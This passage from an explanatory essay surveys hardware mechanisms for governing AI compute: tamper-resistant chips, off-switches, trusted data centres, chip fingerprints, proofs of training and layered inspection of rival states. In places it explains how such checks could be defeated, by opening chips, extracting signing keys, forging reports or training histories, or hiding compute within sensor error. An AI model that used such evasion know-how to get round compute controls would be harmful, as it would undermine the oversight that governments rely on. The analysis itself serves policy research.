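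Petrie and Aarne want the system to be secure against non-invasive attacks, because these can scale to many devices, and resistant to invasive ones. In the formula's terms, they want to close off attacks with a low v and make the remaining ones expensive. They also treat cost to the honest user as part of the problem. They roughly guess that developers might accept an extra cost of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with support from the top.

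James Petrie has also proposed putting the protection inside the chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of small security blocks, each of which disables a piece of essential logic when its licence runs out. According to Ansari, a block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker with a laser would have thousands of places to attack on every chip, which should raise v a great deal.

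Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for defences against electrical interference and leaked signals. A single enclosure lets engineers concentrate their defences but gives an attacker a single target. Repeating one block thousands of times also repeats any logical mistake in it, so an attack that exploits the mistake might defeat every copy at once.

None of these designs can rely on the large number of chips for protection when the attacker wants a secret rather than the use of the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could place its model on flexHEG devices in another country, which could use the model without being able to copy it. If that country opens one device and reads out the model, it doesn't need to open another. In the formula, n is 1, and w is the value of the whole model, perhaps billions of dollars. An enclosure good enough to stop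 a state from unlocking 100,000 chips could still be far too weak to protect the model.

Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding protection to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could probably separate it from the chip more easily. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which gives guidance on protecting AI systems against nation-state attackers, likewise tells buyers to specify tamper protection before the chip's design goes to the factory.

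Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very optimistic. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reported that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, but that none were active when the essay came out. Governments therefore can't yet buy a chip that has been shown to resist a state, though the lack of progress is only weak evidence about whether the design could work.

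### When evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari recommends a more modest goal than a tamper-proof chip. Breaking the rules should cost companies, and well-funded groups without state backing, more than following them. If a state breaks the rules, the violation should leave evidence that others can find later. Ansari compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material, but the agency cannot switch off the country's reactors.

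This is a sensible standard for a treaty, but it assumes a state that minds being caught. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert and overt adversaries. A covert adversary wants to cheat while appearing to comply, so tamper evidence can deter it. An overt adversary breaks the seal openly and keeps the chips, so stopping it requires a device that disables itself before the attacker gets control. A device that can do this is much harder to build than a seal.

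China's position under American export controls is closer to the overt case. A Chinese buyer of smuggled chips has signed no treaty and already expects the United States to refuse further sales. Evidence of tampering might help investigators find the smuggler, but it would give the buyer little reason to stop.

Whether a break makes a policy "worthless", as Heim put it, also depends on what the government gave up in return for the mechanism. Suppose the United States adds a location check to chips that it already sells to Malaysia. If someone defeats the check, the United States is in roughly the same position as before it added the check. But suppose it allows sales to China only because the chips can't form large clusters. If a software update removes that limit, China has the clusters, and the United States can't take the chips back.

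Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and their co-authors consider this kind of exchange in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They think good monitoring could reduce the need for export controls, but that confidence in it "might need to be extremely high" before a government rolled them back. Even then, they expect governments to want several layers of defence. They think hardware could more realistically keep the controls from spreading to more countries, such as those through which smugglers send chips to China. The mechanism would not need to be as reliable for that use, because the direct ban on sales to China would remain if it failed.

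## When the chip's surroundings need protection

Heim pointed out in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that cutting into a chip takes physical access, which a cloud provider's customers don't have. A customer can still attack the chip through software, but when the rental contract ends, the provider resets the machine, writes fresh firmware onto it and checks its integrity.

This reset is strong because the first code a chip runs often sits in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite over a network, so the chip restarts from code the customer can't have changed. The seller of an exported chip can't reset it or cut off access unless the owner cooperates.

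### Safe havens and a compute bank

Heim suggested building "safe havens of AI compute", where trusted operators keep the chips, so any mechanisms inside them are much more likely to work. Heim thought the market was already moving this way, because large data centres are cheaper to run and most AI labs are cloud providers or partner with one. A government that wanted safe havens would mainly need to secure data centres that companies were already building.

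Wiblin suggested that hardware-enabled mechanisms could flourish in such places. Heim replied that "maybe you don't even need them there", because somebody trustworthy is running the machines. So chip mechanisms are easiest to protect where they are needed least, since a provider with custody of the chips can enforce most rules through its own software. The mechanisms might still help a provider check its own machines or convince a distant regulator that it keeps its promises. According to CNAS, Google already uses a hardware-based system to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

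At the extreme, Heim imagined a compute bank, in which a new international agency would manage data centres around the world and decide who could use them, mainly for the largest AI systems. He borrowed the idea from nuclear fuel banks, which hold reserves for countries that lose their normal supply, and offered it as a thought rather than a worked-out plan. The comparison is imperfect because a country that draws on a fuel bank receives the fuel, whereas a compute bank's customers would never receive the chips and could lose access overnight.

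### Three kinds of holder

How much a chip must withstand depends on who holds it. The table compares a renter, a company that owns its chips in a friendly country, and a rival state. Heim spoke directly about renters. The other two columns are inferences from Heim's argument, and Heim has not endorsed them in this form.

| | Renter in a trusted data centre | Company with its own chips in a friendly country | Rival state with its own chips |
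|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | A customer working over the network | The owner, an employee or a reseller | A government with laboratories and time |
| What software can secure | Usage limits, resets and access | Location and usage reports, while the owner runs the software | Very little by itself |
| What the chip must resist | Software attacks | Software attacks and modestly funded physical ones | Expert physical attacks and sabotage during manufacture |
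| Protection around the chip | Ordinary locks and guards | Seals and surprise inspections | Constant monitoring that both sides accept |

When a customer rents a chip, the provider's custody of it stops the customer from opening it but doesn't reveal what the customer is computing. Heim noted that Netflix rents computers from Amazon, which has a competing video service, because Netflix trusts that Amazon can't see what it is computing. A safe haven therefore also needs rules about who the customers are and what they must disclose.

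For the company in a friendly country, evidence of tampering may be enough, because a court can fine the company. Inspectors don't need to examine every chip either. If a share f of the chips has been altered and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of a company's chips have been altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, whether the company owns 30,000 chips or 300,000. The inspectors must be able to recognise an altered chip, and their visits should be a surprise so that the company can't hide any first.

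The same calculation applies in a rival state only if that state lets the inspectors in. If the rival designed or made the chips itself, outsiders also worry that it rigged them from the start.

### Checking chips from outside

Heim named several ways to check whether a mechanism is still in place on chips someone else holds. The cheapest is remote verification, which can use the signed reports described earlier, but anyone who has extracted the signing key can forge them.

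A physical unclonable function, which Heim mentioned in passing, is one way to make forgery harder. It is a circuit whose responses depend on tiny, random manufacturing differences, so two chips with the same design respond differently and nobody can deliberately build a copy. At the factory, the maker sends each chip a set of inputs and records the responses. Years later, someone elsewhere can send one of those inputs and compare the response with the record. A chip can also use the circuit to regenerate its secret key at each start, which leaves no stored key for an attacker to read while the power is off.

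With some designs of these functions, an attacker who collects enough responses can train a program to predict the rest. A genuine response also identifies the chip but doesn't show whether it is running forbidden software. Sastry and colleagues discuss the functions as possible identity tags for an international chip registry, but they call the idea preliminary and say that how to add such tags cheaply is an open question.

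Heim's last suggestion was on-site inspection, with inspectors testing the mechanism "by running some numbers". If the chips belong to a fixed set, for example, an inspector could try to send data at full speed to a chip outside the set. Inspectors could also take a few chips away, strip them layer by layer and use an electron microscope to compare the circuits with the agreed design. This destroys the chips, so it suits only a small sample.

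Sastry and colleagues warn that an inspection to count chips might reveal other secrets. They also think monitoring the computations themselves with current techniques is probably too intrusive for use between countries.

### Proving a claim instead of stopping a use

A chip can block some uses, or it can allow any use and produce evidence of what its owner did. Heim found the second approach "way more exciting", and summed it up as "Can you prove you did X?" A company could announce that it would train only models below a certain size, then show that it had done so. Heim compared this to a country that could prove how many nuclear missiles it had. Rivals often fail to reach agreements that would benefit both because neither can trust the other's promises, and a proof that both accept would remove part of the problem.

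Another reason to prefer proofs, which Heim did not give, is that an honest owner who wants others to believe a claim gains by keeping the proof system working, whereas the owner of a throttled chip gains by breaking the throttle. The hardware must still resist tampering, because a dishonest owner would gain by forging a proof.

For a fuller scheme, Heim recommended Yonadav Shavit's paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. Heim said that it describes a whole system of checks but rests on many open questions. In outline, a check of this kind works as follows:

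1. During training, the chips regularly sign a short fingerprint of the model's current parameters, so the developer can't rewrite the history later.
2. The developer keeps full copies of the parameters from those moments, along with the training data and code.
3. An inspector picks a few stretches of the training run at random and repeats them on trusted chips. Each saved copy should lead to approximately the next one.
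4. The inspector adds up the compute for everything the developer has declared and compares the total with what the developer's chips could have done.

Heim thought it was "definitely possible" to prove that a training run took place. It is harder to prove that no other training did. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. It proves that one training run took 500,000 of them, and says it used the other 400,000 to answer customers' questions and simulate the climate. If the second claim is false, the company may have secretly trained another model almost as large.

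Heim explained that to show it didn't do a training run, a company has to find a direct "proof of non-training" or prove that its chips were busy with other work the whole time. The second option could mean storing customers' private questions so that an inspector can repeat some of the work, but the results may not match because a model does not always give exactly the same answer twice. Heim described these as open research questions in 2023.

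Even proofs of training are less settled than Heim's remark suggests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a cheat might invent a plausible training history without doing the training. Inspectors can add tests to catch this, but it is unclear which would be enough. Ansari similarly listed cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that treaties need most and that are least mature.

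### Six layers for checking a rival state

Heim is the last of five authors on the Baker paper, and contributed strategic guidance, research management, editing and feedback. Baker wrote most of it. The paper covers agreements about AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and draws on interviews with 18 experts.

Baker and colleagues assume that a government might coordinate its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers to deceive the other side. Most security engineering trusts at least one of these, as a bank trusts the firm that made its key-storage device. The other side must establish four things: that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheating state will choose whichever is easiest to fake, so even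 excellent proofs of training help little if it can hide a data centre.

They propose six layers of verification:

1. security features inside the AI chips, which would sign records of the chips' work
2. network taps, which would copy samples of the data that passes between chips
3. sensors that would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
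6. national intelligence.

The chip features offer the clearest view because they can record the code and data directly, but they also have the worst security problems. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a highly certified security component. Flaws in the silicon could also be expensive to fix. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion.

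Separate devices avoid some of these problems. Engineers can add them to chips already in use and design them for security instead of speed. Both governments can examine the plans and take apart randomly chosen devices. But the devices must work out from outside the chip what it is doing. If power sensors had a 5% margin of error, the company with 900,000 chip-days could hide 45,000 of them. A server connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second fills a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a network tap can keep only samples of the data.

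Someone also has to analyse the records without stealing them. For this, Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" in which the two sides split custody. The inspecting side supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the room around them and everything that leaves it, so it can be sure its models stay inside. This is far more practical than joint custody of every data centre, because the cluster repeats only a sample of the work.

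Using human sources requires no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project would have many people who might talk. But a state can keep the group small and watch it closely, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people involved. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code, so human sources may already be a weaker check than they were in 2025.

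Combining the layers helps because they fail in different ways. If each of three layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a cheat would escape all three only one time in eight. Human sources also protect the technical layers, because a state that wants to alter thousands of chips needs engineers to do it, and any of them might report it. In practice the failures won't be fully independent, since the same security service may be guarding the chips, coaching staff for interviews and hunting for informers.

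Baker and colleagues think all six layers could eventually work. Until research makes substantial progress, however, they think a state could probably get around the chip features and separate devices. For now, that leaves human sources, whose reliability they call unclear.

### Who guards the guards

Trusted custody would give the operator of a compute bank the power to decide which companies, universities and countries may build advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control of compute could help powerful companies capture their regulators or help governments suppress dissent. A central record of who is computing what would also be a valuable target for spies.

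They propose five guardrails. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, which is feasible because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022. Governments should also use technology that protects privacy, so that a regulator might learn only whether a computation complied with the rules. They should reserve controls on compute for harms so large that punishment afterwards would be inadequate. Regulators should review the rules at least once a year. The law should limit what regulators can demand, with protections such as judicial review and public reporting.

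These are sensible limits in a country with independent courts. An international compute bank would need equivalents, but it is hard to see which court could overrule an agency that the major powers set up together, or who would enforce the ruling.

A rival state may refuse to cooperate. Heim counts the power to cut off a customer as an advantage of the cloud, but it also gives China a good reason not to train its most important models in a data centre that the United States can switch off. China may also reject inspectors as spies. Baker and colleagues note that other governments could treat a refusal as a sign of cheating, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and could still use their own intelligence services. But this works best against a state that has already signed an agreement.

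Baker and colleagues describe a compromise on licensing that might make an agreement easier to accept. A state would issue licences to its own chips from a small, known set of machines, and the other side would monitor all communication with those machines. The other side would see every licence but couldn't refuse one, so it couldn't use licensing to shut down its rival's data centres. It also couldn't use the chips to stop a violation, and would have to respond by other means, such as sanctions.
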